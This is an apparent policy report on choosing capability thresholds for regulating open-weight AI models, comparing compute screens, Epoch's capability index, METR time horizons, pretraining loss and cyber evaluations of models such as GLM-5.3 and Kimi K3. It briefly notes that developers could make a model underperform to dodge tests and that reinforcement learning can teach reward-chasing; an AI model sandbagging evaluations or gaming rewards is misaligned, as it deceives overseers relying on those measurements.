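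A compute threshold also exempts most small developers without a review of their finances, because they can't afford a large training run. California's legislators doubted that compute alone would protect start-ups and added a revenue floor of $100 million to SB 53, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. A later Assembly analysis records an increase in the floor to $500 million.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued that regulators should use a compute threshold only to find models that may be risky, then use evaluations to decide which safeguards those models need. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom asked to advise California, similarly recommended using compute only as an initial filter. It also said regulators should be able to update the threshold, or replace compute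 with another measure, when the technology changes.

The compute threshold is awkward to update. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but training runs are also getting larger, so more models exceed any fixed threshold each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to handle many qualifying models or raise the threshold over time.

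That lesson matters most when crossing the threshold triggers audits and lengthy tests. If it only triggers a set of benchmarks, testing a few hundred models over several years should be manageable, and the regulator can set a low threshold. The number of models above a threshold low enough to catch Kimi K2, such as 2 × 10^24 FLOP, is hard to forecast. Epoch warns that its projections are likely to undercount models further below the frontier, because developers document them less often.

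### Other ways to choose which models to score

A short battery of cheap benchmarks measures ability directly, so a capable model can't escape it by being trained efficiently. The questions need to be of the right difficulty, because the battery can't separate strong models that all score near 100 percent or show how weak a model is if it scores near zero. Someone would have to replace the questions as models improved. Testing also can't start until the developer has a working model, and a developer that wanted to avoid further tests could make its model perform badly. A general battery could miss a specialised model, such as one that is unusually good at virology but mediocre at everything else.

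Regulators could instead select developers by size. An earlier paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended regulating the large companies that build the most powerful models, because criteria based on a model's characteristics may quickly go out of date and are hard to update. A company's size is easy to establish, and the screen would include its low-compute models. But it would also cover every minor model that Amazon or Alibaba publishes, and it would miss a small laboratory with an efficient method.

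Checking whether a model descends from one already covered is a narrower test, but it addresses a gap in the compute estimate. Ansari relays four techniques for staying below a compute threshold, three of which involve fine-tuning an existing model, reusing parts of it or expanding it. A screen based on descent could catch all three. It would also catch the version of Heron fine-tuned on virology papers, a step that adds very little compute. However, most fine-tuned models are harmless, and Hugging Face hosts many of them. A workable rule would have to exclude minor changes, perhaps based on the content of the new training data. Distillation is harder to include, because the new model's weights need not come from the old one and the developer may not admit to copying.

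### How two stages multiply

The test never scores a model that the first screen leaves out, however low the cut-off. Overall coverage is therefore a product:

coverage = share of frontier releases that the screen selects × share of those selected that reach the cut-off

In the earlier example, which had no first screen, a cut-off of 150 caught four of five frontier open releases. Suppose that only three of the five took more than 10^25 operations to train, and that one of those three is the release that scored below 150. The screen selects three of the five releases and the cut-off catches two of those three, so coverage is 3/5 × 2/3, or 40 percent.

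The cut-off's catch rate has to be measured on the models that the compute screen selected, and it can be higher or lower than the rate for all frontier releases. Multiplying 60 percent by the original coverage of 80 percent gives 48 percent, which is wrong because the 80 percent included two models that the screen left out and nobody would now score. If the low scorer had instead been one of those two, the cut-off would have caught all three remaining models, for coverage of 60 percent.

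In either case, lowering the cut-off to 140 can't raise coverage above 60 percent. Only a better screen can do that, and it is better for that screen to include too many models than too few. Scoring a model unnecessarily takes some computing and staff time, but if the screen misses a frontier open model, its weights are released without a score.

A regulator could widen the screen by joining several tests with "or", so that a model is scored if it exceeds 10^25 operations, comes from a large developer or descends from a covered model. If one of the two low-compute releases in the example came from Alibaba, this screen would select four of the five releases. The main duties in SB 53 apply only when both compute and revenue exceed a threshold. If one of the three high-compute releases came from a start-up below the revenue threshold, a screen that required both would select only two.

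## How a capability score is built

Once the first screen has selected a model, someone has to turn its test results into a number. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks whose answers are marked to give a percentage. A single benchmark makes a poor trigger because it covers few skills and soon stops distinguishing between strong models. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score for general capability.

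### From many percentages to one number

The index uses a formula from item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many modern exams:

expected score = σ(a(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The steepness, a, sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. If a is 1, a model one unit above the benchmark should score 73 percent, a model two units above it 88 percent, and a model one unit below it 27 percent. (On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns 25 percent, so the bottom of the scale has to start there.)

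Suppose there are two benchmarks, Basic and Advanced, each with a steepness of 1, and three models:

| Model | Basic | Advanced | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wren | 88% | not taken | 2 |
| Lark | 95% | 50% | 3 |
| Rook | not taken | 73% | 4 |

The zero point is arbitrary, so let Basic's difficulty be 0. Wren's 88 percent on Basic then puts it at 2, and Lark's 95 percent puts it at about 3. Lark scored 50 percent on Advanced, so the difficulty of Advanced must also be about 3. Rook's 73 percent on Advanced puts it one unit higher, at 4. Wren and Rook have no test in common, but they can be compared because Lark took both tests. The formula also predicts that Wren should score about 27 percent on Advanced and Rook about 98 percent on Basic, the two tests they didn't take.

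The link is fragile when only one model provides it. If Lark had scored 97 percent on Basic instead of 95, its capability would be about 3.5, and so would the difficulty of Advanced. Rook would rise to 4.5 even though its own results had not changed. Rook's capability also depends on the steepness of Advanced. If the steepness were 2, Rook's 73 percent would put it only half a unit above the benchmark's difficulty.

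Nobody knows the difficulties or steepnesses in advance, so a computer estimates them together with the capabilities by looking for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. In November 2025 Epoch AI did this for about 200 models and 40 benchmarks. Combining existing results instead of running new tests made its index very cheap, but the data are thin. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that a typical model has taken only a minority of the benchmarks, whereas designers of human ability tests may try hundreds of questions on thousands of people.

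The score's units are arbitrary. GPT-5 scored 2.7 when Epoch introduced the method and scores 150 now, because Epoch changed the scale to set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A law with a cut-off of 150 would therefore have to specify the version of the index as well as the number.

### How precise the score is

Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty by refitting the index to 500 resampled versions of the data. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. By 1 September 2026, Epoch AI's estimate was 153.1, with a 90 percent interval from 151.3 to 155.1. New results for other models or benchmarks can change a model's score even if the model itself stays the same. A cut-off of 153.5 would have covered Gemini 3 Pro under the earlier estimate but not under the later one.

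On 1 September the highest score was 162.5 (interval 159.3 to 165.8), for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were all within 1.5 points of it. Frontier scores have risen about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, the 6.5-point width of Fable 5's interval equals more than five months of progress. If the trend held, a record-setting model released on 3 December would score about 169.

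Some intervals are much wider. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 143.8, with an interval from 140.5 to 157.8, and MiniMax-M2.7 scored 146.0, with an interval from 138.5 to 147.9. This is probably because the models had too few test results or inconsistent ones, and a regulator could reduce the uncertainty by running more benchmarks. It could also stop old scores from drifting by fixing the difficulty and steepness of each benchmark and using those values for every new model. The remaining uncertainty would come from the new model's own results and from the fixed values.

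### Why Anthropic's version is not comparable

Anthropic adapted Epoch's code and added private benchmarks. According to a reference page entitled *Epoch AI*, the internal version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models have results on both the public and the private tests. Those models link the two groups of tests, as Lark does in the example, and a weak link makes the scores hard to compare.

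Older models still score similarly on both versions, but neither version is consistently higher. OpenAI's o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's version and 147.1 on the public one, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 140 and 141.8. Adding a constant therefore wouldn't convert one scale to the other. The problem is greatest for an unreleased model, because it may have no public results. *Over eight months of progress in two* reads a score of about 161 for Claude Mythos Preview from one of Anthropic's charts, but that wouldn't show whether the model exceeded a cut-off of 160 on Epoch's index. Outsiders also can't recalculate the score without the private benchmarks.

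### What a legal trigger needs

A capability score used as a legal trigger can delay a company's release, so it has to be accurate for individual models near the cut-off, whereas a research index can be useful even if it misplaces some models. The test behind a legal trigger must be linked to the danger at issue and have enough hard tasks that the best models don't get the maximum score. Someone other than the developer must be able to repeat the measurement, and training for the test should not change the result much.

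The ECI measures general ability, so it indicates danger only indirectly. Kimi K3.1 Pro shows that a developer can hold back cyber ability separately. The available benchmarks also favour work that is easy to mark. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress may have been slower on tasks where correctness is harder to verify. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had the same concern about Anthropic's internal index and thought it might overstate the company's real improvement.

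Combining benchmarks helps because a single benchmark stops distinguishing between strong models once they near its maximum score. This can happen quickly, as it did with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam from 2020. According to Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent on it, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent. In the ECI formula with a steepness of 1, a score of 93 percent puts a model 2.6 units above the benchmark. A model that answered every sound question correctly would get about that estimate whether its ability was slightly or far beyond what MMLU can measure.

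Scores on newer tests are rising quickly too. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5 percent to 25 percent during 2025. An index can outlast any one benchmark if someone keeps adding harder ones. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that harder benchmarks are running short and suggests testing models on unsolved problems instead. Solving one would be good evidence of ability, but failing would reveal little, and each problem works as a test only until someone publishes a solution.

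This problem affects a threshold less than a forecast of AI progress, because the tests only have to separate models just above the cut-off from those just below it. If the cut-off is 150, it doesn't matter that the benchmarks can't distinguish a 165 from a 170. The ceiling becomes a problem when the cut-off is near the top of the scale, as it would be in a rule aimed only at the very strongest models.

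Epoch's public data and code let outsiders repeat its calculations, but the underlying test scores are harder to reproduce. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* explains that a score depends on the model's settings, the software that connects it to the test, the tools available and the marking method. For example, one tester might let a model run code while another takes its first answer. The post's author bets that small changes to each of these would reorder the top five models on most benchmarks. A rule would have to specify them all, as well as how much computing the model may use.

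Training a model for the test is easiest when the questions are public. Under a capability threshold, such training mostly causes false positives, because it makes the model look stronger than it is. Building the index from many benchmarks makes the score harder to inflate, or to hold down to avoid the rule.

### A score for a single danger

A regulator worried about cyberattacks could measure cyber skills directly, as the NSA does with its classified benchmark. In Cybench, a public benchmark, AI agents attempt security challenges. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes more realistic tests called threat simulations. For a biological weapons threat, evaluators might ask some novices to carry out a simulated version of the core steps with the model and others to do so without it. The score is how much the model raises the novices' success rate.

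Suppose that 10 percent of the novices succeed without the model and 30 percent succeed with it. That increase of 20 percentage points measures the danger much more directly than a maths score does. But the test is still a simulation, and we would need further evidence to know how well it predicts real harm. The test also takes far longer than running a benchmark, and a second group of novices could give a different result. With 30 people in each group, an increase of 20 points would mean only six extra successes.

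Benchmarks that test for a single danger are cheaper and easier to repeat, but they also can't separate models well once scores approach 100 percent. The unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro already solved 90.5 percent of a hard security benchmark. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder to train for the test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the result, which was Koopman's objection to the NSA's benchmark.

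A general capability score can help forecast results on specialist tests. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) projected models' ratings on a general leaderboard and used those to forecast their results on Cybench and two other benchmarks. It made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, meaning less or more effort to find the prompts and tools that bring out a model's best performance. Such forecasts can indicate when cyber skills are likely to reach a given level across the industry. They are less useful as a substitute for specialist tests of an individual model, since a developer can deliberately make its cyber skills weaker or stronger than its general score would suggest.

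A single-danger score also covers only the danger that someone thought to test. A rule could use several scores and apply if any of them reached its cut-off. Such a rule would catch a model specialized in virology that a general set of tests could miss.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon expresses ability as the length of a task. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve of the agents' success rate against the human time:

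chance of success = σ(a(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The formula is nearly the same as ECI's, but it uses measured human time instead of estimated difficulty. The tasks range from single steps that take a second to projects on which experts can make progress for eight hours, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*.

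The measure looks attractive for a law because hours are easier to grasp than index points, but the estimates become very uncertain for the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, according to Understanding AI. An evaluator could not be sure whether that model was above or below a cut-off of eight hours, or even 48. The estimate is uncertain mainly because there are too few long tasks that the model fails.

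Lewis also found that a model's estimated time horizon can fall when it does better on short tasks. Opus 4.6 failed some of these tasks, and editing the data so that it succeeds at all of them lowers its estimate by about 25 percent, from 12 hours to 9. Lewis attributes this to METR fitting one curve to all the tasks, even though success falls off more sharply among the long tasks than among the short ones. Without the failures on short tasks, the best-fitting curve is steeper and drops below 50 percent at a shorter task length. If the threshold were ten hours, a developer could in principle escape the rule by making its model better at short tasks.

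The human times depend on who does the task. On maintenance tasks from METR's own code, its engineers were about ten times faster than the outside professionals it timed, so the same job could count as a one-hour or a ten-hour task. Another evaluator would need to use the same tasks and recorded times to get a comparable score.

Time horizons appear to be shorter on ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that in October 2026 its agents succeeded at 46 percent of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. This suggests a time horizon of a few hours at most, eight months after Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours on METR's tasks. The comparison is rough because the models, tasks and methods of estimating human time all differ. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such figures to argue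 that tasks a computer can mark are tidier than real work and make models look more capable. As a threshold, the time horizon is most relevant to dangers that involve long stretches of independent software work, such as some cyberattacks, and doesn't directly measure whether a chatbot can advise someone on growing a pathogen.

### Pretraining loss

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies track pretraining loss, which can be measured without exam questions. The companies would agree on limits that none would cross until they had better ways to monitor their models. He meant these as limits on development, to be combined with other measurements, but a law could also use loss as a trigger for testing.

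Loss measures how much probability a model gives, on average, to the token that comes next in text it hasn't seen. OpenAI measured a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4 on its own code. If those figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 typically gave the right token a probability of about 40 percent. A loss of 0.76, at which Pachocki says a model began producing groundbreaking mathematics, corresponds to 47 percent. He expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

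The best argument for using loss is that it can keep falling as models improve, whereas benchmarks test abilities that someone has already thought of and developers have to keep replacing them. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since. Loss has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly, but nobody knows where it is. Pachocki expects smaller reductions to bring larger gains in ability as models approach that floor.

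The main weakness is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning or anything else that happens after pretraining. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had already described this gap in laws based on the assumption that progress comes from larger pretraining runs. Kaplan answered OpenAI by comparing GPT-4.5, which had a loss of 0.876, with o3, which had a loss of 0.902. A limit set between the two would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the stronger o3 through. Epoch's public index also ranks o3 higher, at 147.1 against 137.6.

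Anthropic's models show the same pattern. According to IT之家, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal index. The blog thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in loss. They are 27 points apart on Epoch's index, but a rule based on loss would have barely distinguished them.

The two kinds of measure also differ for 2026, when the trend in OpenAI's loss changed sharply but the trend in the ECI did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesized on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. If so, two models with the same loss could differ considerably in capability when allowed to reason at length.

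Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data, so only the shapes of two companies' curves can be compared, not their levels. Comparing levels takes unusual cooperation. Microsoft could report a comparable loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because OpenAI let it use the same test text and both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. A regulator could keep its own secret test text and measure loss per byte, so that differences in how models divide text into tokens would not matter. It would also need the model as it was after pretraining, so a developer that publishes only the finished version would have to hand over the earlier one.

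Kaplan also warned that companies would work around a limit on loss by relying more on reinforcement learning. Badly designed reinforcement learning tasks can teach a model to chase rewards in ways its developer didn't intend, so the rule might encourage a riskier method. He preferred to combine capability benchmarks such as the ECI with outside auditors, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and other checks. An index measured after all training ends also has a more basic advantage for a rule about open-weight models, because it describes the model people will download.

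### An order without reliable distances

Lewis's deeper objection is that no measure of AI capability is known to be an interval scale, on which equal steps mean equal amounts of the thing measured. Celsius is an interval scale because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30. In the ECI formula, moving from 27 to 50 percent on a benchmark with a steepness of 1 counts as one unit, and moving from 50 to 88 percent counts as two. The second gain is twice as large only because Epoch chose the logistic curve. A different curve could fit the results about as well and give different distances.

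The size of the gap between two models' time horizons depends on the scale used. By Lewis's figures, the time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, that one update was a bigger advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, which suits the same data equally well, it was a little over one doubling.

The choice of benchmarks can distort the distances too. Designers want tests that separate the models available at the time, and benchmarks from 2024 onwards are about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones in Epoch's index. Many of these later benchmarks test the kind of reasoning that newer models are good at. Lewis suggests this could explain some of the apparent acceleration in 2024, though he considers the evidence far from conclusive.

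A rule with a fixed cut-off only has to separate models that are at least as capable as some reference model from those that are not, so it doesn't need an interval scale. If someone squares every score, a cut-off of 150 becomes 22,500, and the same models are above it. Lewis accepts that better scores are usually evidence of greater ability, so his argument doesn't defeat such a rule.

Lewis's objection does count against rules that depend on distances between scores. "Within five points of the best model" could mean a small difference in capability at one part of the scale and a large one at another. A cut-off that rises by a set number of points each year has the same problem. The objection applies less to the time-based definition of a frontier open release than to the points-based one, because measuring a lag in days requires only the date on which a closed model first matched the open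 model's score.

Even the order of the models can change with the mix of tests. Suppose one model scores 80 percent on coding and 40 percent on biology, and another scores 60 and 65. With one test of each subject, the second model averages 62.5 and the first 60. If we add another coding test with the same results, the first leads by 67 to 62. The ECI doesn't use plain averages, but its ranking also depends on the mix of tests, and Lewis notes that adding hard coding benchmarks favours models strong at coding. The people who choose the benchmarks for a legal threshold would therefore help decide which models it covers, even if the cut-off stayed the same.

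## How close open-weight models come to the best closed ones

In 2026 the best open-weight models usually trailed the best released closed models by two to six months on general capability tests and by four to seven months on hacking tests. Whether an open release would reach a threshold set at the level of the best closed models depends on these lags, which vary with the tests used and with what counts as catching up. Even a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in what two models can do.

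### General capability

Epoch AI found that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best model of any kind on the ECI. The average difference in score was 8 points (90 percent interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. To measure the lag on each day, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and looked back for the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better, meaning that the open model won at least 5 percent of comparisons on resampled benchmark data.

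That rule favors open models, because it can count them as level with closed ones when they are probably still weaker. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the estimated lag grew to six months. Six months also fits the 8-point gap better, because at the frontier's recent pace, scores take about seven months to rise that much.

How far Kimi K2.6 trailed the best closed models depends on which rule is used. Moonshot published it on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. The best closed model had been GPT-5, at 150.0, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.5, on 18 November 2025. K2.6 was therefore five months behind under the strict rule. But the interval around its score, 148.4 to 159.3, overlapped those of several newer closed models, so the looser rule could count it as level with some of them.

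By Raschka's count, the number of days open-weight models were behind the best closed models at publication varies widely. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Artificial Analysis's index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368, though the index uses a different scale from ECI.

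The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, found a longer lag for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran the downloaded model on its own servers and combined results on cyber, software, science and maths tests into one score. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released on 16 June 2026. Its overall ability was similar to GPT-5.2's, a closed model released in December 2025.

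Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 was two months old when GLM-5.2 came out. But GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private.

The measured gap between the models depends heavily on the test. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent and Claude Mythos Preview scored 92.9. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Mythos Preview scored 80.1. The gap on GPQA is smaller partly because the test is too easy to separate strong models. A threshold based mainly on such tests would make the two models look almost equal.

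The gap on the ECI had narrowed to five points by 1 September, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). That would place the best open-weight model at about 157.5. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but the scores come from Epoch. Mozilla also fitted trends to METR's time horizons and estimated that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, meaning closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long.

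Open models can be further behind on other skills. In September, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photos of partly assembled IKEA furniture.

### Hacking

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models on two kinds of cyber test. The narrower kind is a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application. They range from problems a data analyst might solve to ones that require more than ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

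On these tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In CAISI's separate tests, GLM-5.2's cyber skills were also near those of Opus 4.6, so the model was closer to the frontier on hacking than overall.

AISI's other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan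 rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

These lags were measured against closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. The size of the jump is visible on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. In CAISI's July report, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent, GPT-5.5 40.7 percent and Mythos Preview 57.2 percent.

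Kimi K3 narrowed this gap but remained far behind. The two government institutes tested the model together before Moonshot published the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported scores on ExploitBench of 32 percent for Kimi K3 and 24 percent for GLM-5.2. The leading American models scored 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The leading American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

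On the network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The evaluators called the results preliminary because Moonshot's hosting limited which tests they could run. Their overall cyber estimate for Kimi K3 therefore uses ExploitBench alone and is less certain than the estimates for other models.

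The security company Irregular found the same order. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was clearly better at long attacks than GLM-5.2, which had solved no challenges in one of Irregular's test suites. But Kimi K3 had no verified solves on FrontierCyber, the company's harder set. Its general score, which was only about three months behind the frontier, would have been a poor guide to its hacking ability.

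### Had any open model reached Mythos Preview or GPT-5.6?

White House officials reportedly planned to include open models once they matched Anthropic's Mythos-class models and GPT-5.6. In outside tests published up to early December 2026, no open-weight model matched GPT-5.6 on cyber tasks, though GLM-5.3 may have come close to Mythos Preview.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners joined the testing and that Z.ai then released the weights under the permissive MIT licence.

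The cyber version of Epoch's index combines about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure how well a model can build an exploit, meaning a working attack on a known flaw. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models in October, matching the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count back from October, which dates those closed models to between mid-March and late April.

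Mythos Preview came out on 7 April, in the middle of that period, so GLM-5.3 might have matched it on this index, or only the closed models released just before it. If Epoch instead counted from GLM-5.3's release in August, GLM-5.3 would have matched only the closed models of January or February, well before Mythos Preview. Either way, GLM-5.3 almost certainly scored below GPT-5.6, which came out after the late-April GPT-5.5.

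GLM-5.3 can do real damage without matching either model. Browser makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the fix shows the attacker where to look. But the attack is practical, and testing open models only once they equal Mythos Preview would miss it.

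Kimi K3.1 Pro is a stronger general model than GLM-5.3's predecessors, but it is unclear how it ranks on cyber capability. Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that the filtered model still beat Kimi K3 on the company's internal test. Because the test is internal, the score can't be compared with the ExploitBench results for Mythos Preview or GPT-5.6.

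### Biology

The lag in biological capability is much less clear. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and found that it answered more often and in more detail than the American models. But this was a test of safeguards, and it didn't measure whether the answers were correct. A model that readily gave long, wrong instructions would do badly on it, even though it would be little help to someone building a weapon.

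CAISI also ran FrontierScience, a set of olympiad-level problems in physics, chemistry and biology. GLM-5.2 scored 74.5 percent, GPT-5.5 79.0 and Mythos Preview 83.0, each plus or minus about three points. Solving such problems is only loosely related to helping a novice in a laboratory. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other capabilities, so a regulator can't assume that open models are four to seven months behind in biology too.

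### Open releases and their scores

The table gives ECI scores for open-weight releases from May 2025 onwards, with Epoch's intervals in brackets. All the differences come from a single edition of the index (May 2026) because scores change between editions. Closed scores for June to August 2026 are from the September edition, and those for November and December are from the October edition. In three rows the closed score is a minimum, because OpenAI's o3-pro may have scored higher than Grok 4. A dash marks a missing value.

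| Open release | Weights published | Public ECI (interval) | Best closed score by then | Difference | Cyber result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 (139.2–148.2) | 147.3 (o3) | 5.1 | – |
| Kimi K2 | 12 July 2025 | 140.6 (137.2–147.3) | At least 147.4 (Grok 4) | At least 6.8 | – |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 (142.3–153.0) | At least 147.4 (Grok 4) | At least 1.6 | – |
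| gpt-oss-120b | 5 August 2025 | 140.8 (135.3–148.0) | At least 147.4 (Grok 4) | At least 6.6 | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 145.6 (142.4–152.1) | 150.0 (GPT-5) | 4.4 | Modest gain on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 (143.3–152.5) | 153.5 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 7.0 | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 (145.1–154.6) | 154.2 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 6.0 | – |
| GLM-5 | 11 February 2026 | 146.6 (143.9–153.0) | 155.9 (GPT-5.3 Codex) | 9.3 | – |
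| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 (148.4–159.3) | 157.7 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 6.1 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | – | 159.4 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | – | 5 months behind on separate tasks, more on a network attack |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | – | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | – | 4 months behind on separate tasks, almost 7 on a network attack |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | – | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | – | 32% on ExploitBench, against 76.2% for leading US models |
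| GLM-5.3 | Late August 2026 | – | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | – | 6–7 months behind on Epoch's cyber index |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | – | Above 166 (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra) | – | 81.0% on Moonshot's own test |
| Ergo | 1 December 2026 | – | Above 166 (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra) | – | – |

Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking came closest, perhaps within two points of the best closed model, but less than two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5, which raised the top closed score to 150. The gap on the day an open model is released therefore depends partly on whether it comes out just before or just after a new closed model.

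Epoch AI also estimates training compute for eight of these models. All eight are below the EU's compute threshold of 10^25 operations, and DeepSeek V4 Pro is the closest to it at 9.7 × 10^24. If those estimates are right, a first screen at that threshold would have left them all unscored.

The only cyber entry for 2025 comes from CAISI's test of Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model. Kimi K2 Thinking was only 4.4 points behind GPT-5 on the ECI, but CAISI found it little better than DeepSeek V3.1 at cyber and mathematics.

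### What makes the lag look too small

Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and says a plausible reason is that their developers may train harder for public ones. If so, an index built mostly from public results overstates how close open models are to closed ones. The contrast between Z.ai's description of GLM-5.2 and CAISI's private software test also suggests this, although a single test could suit one model better than another.

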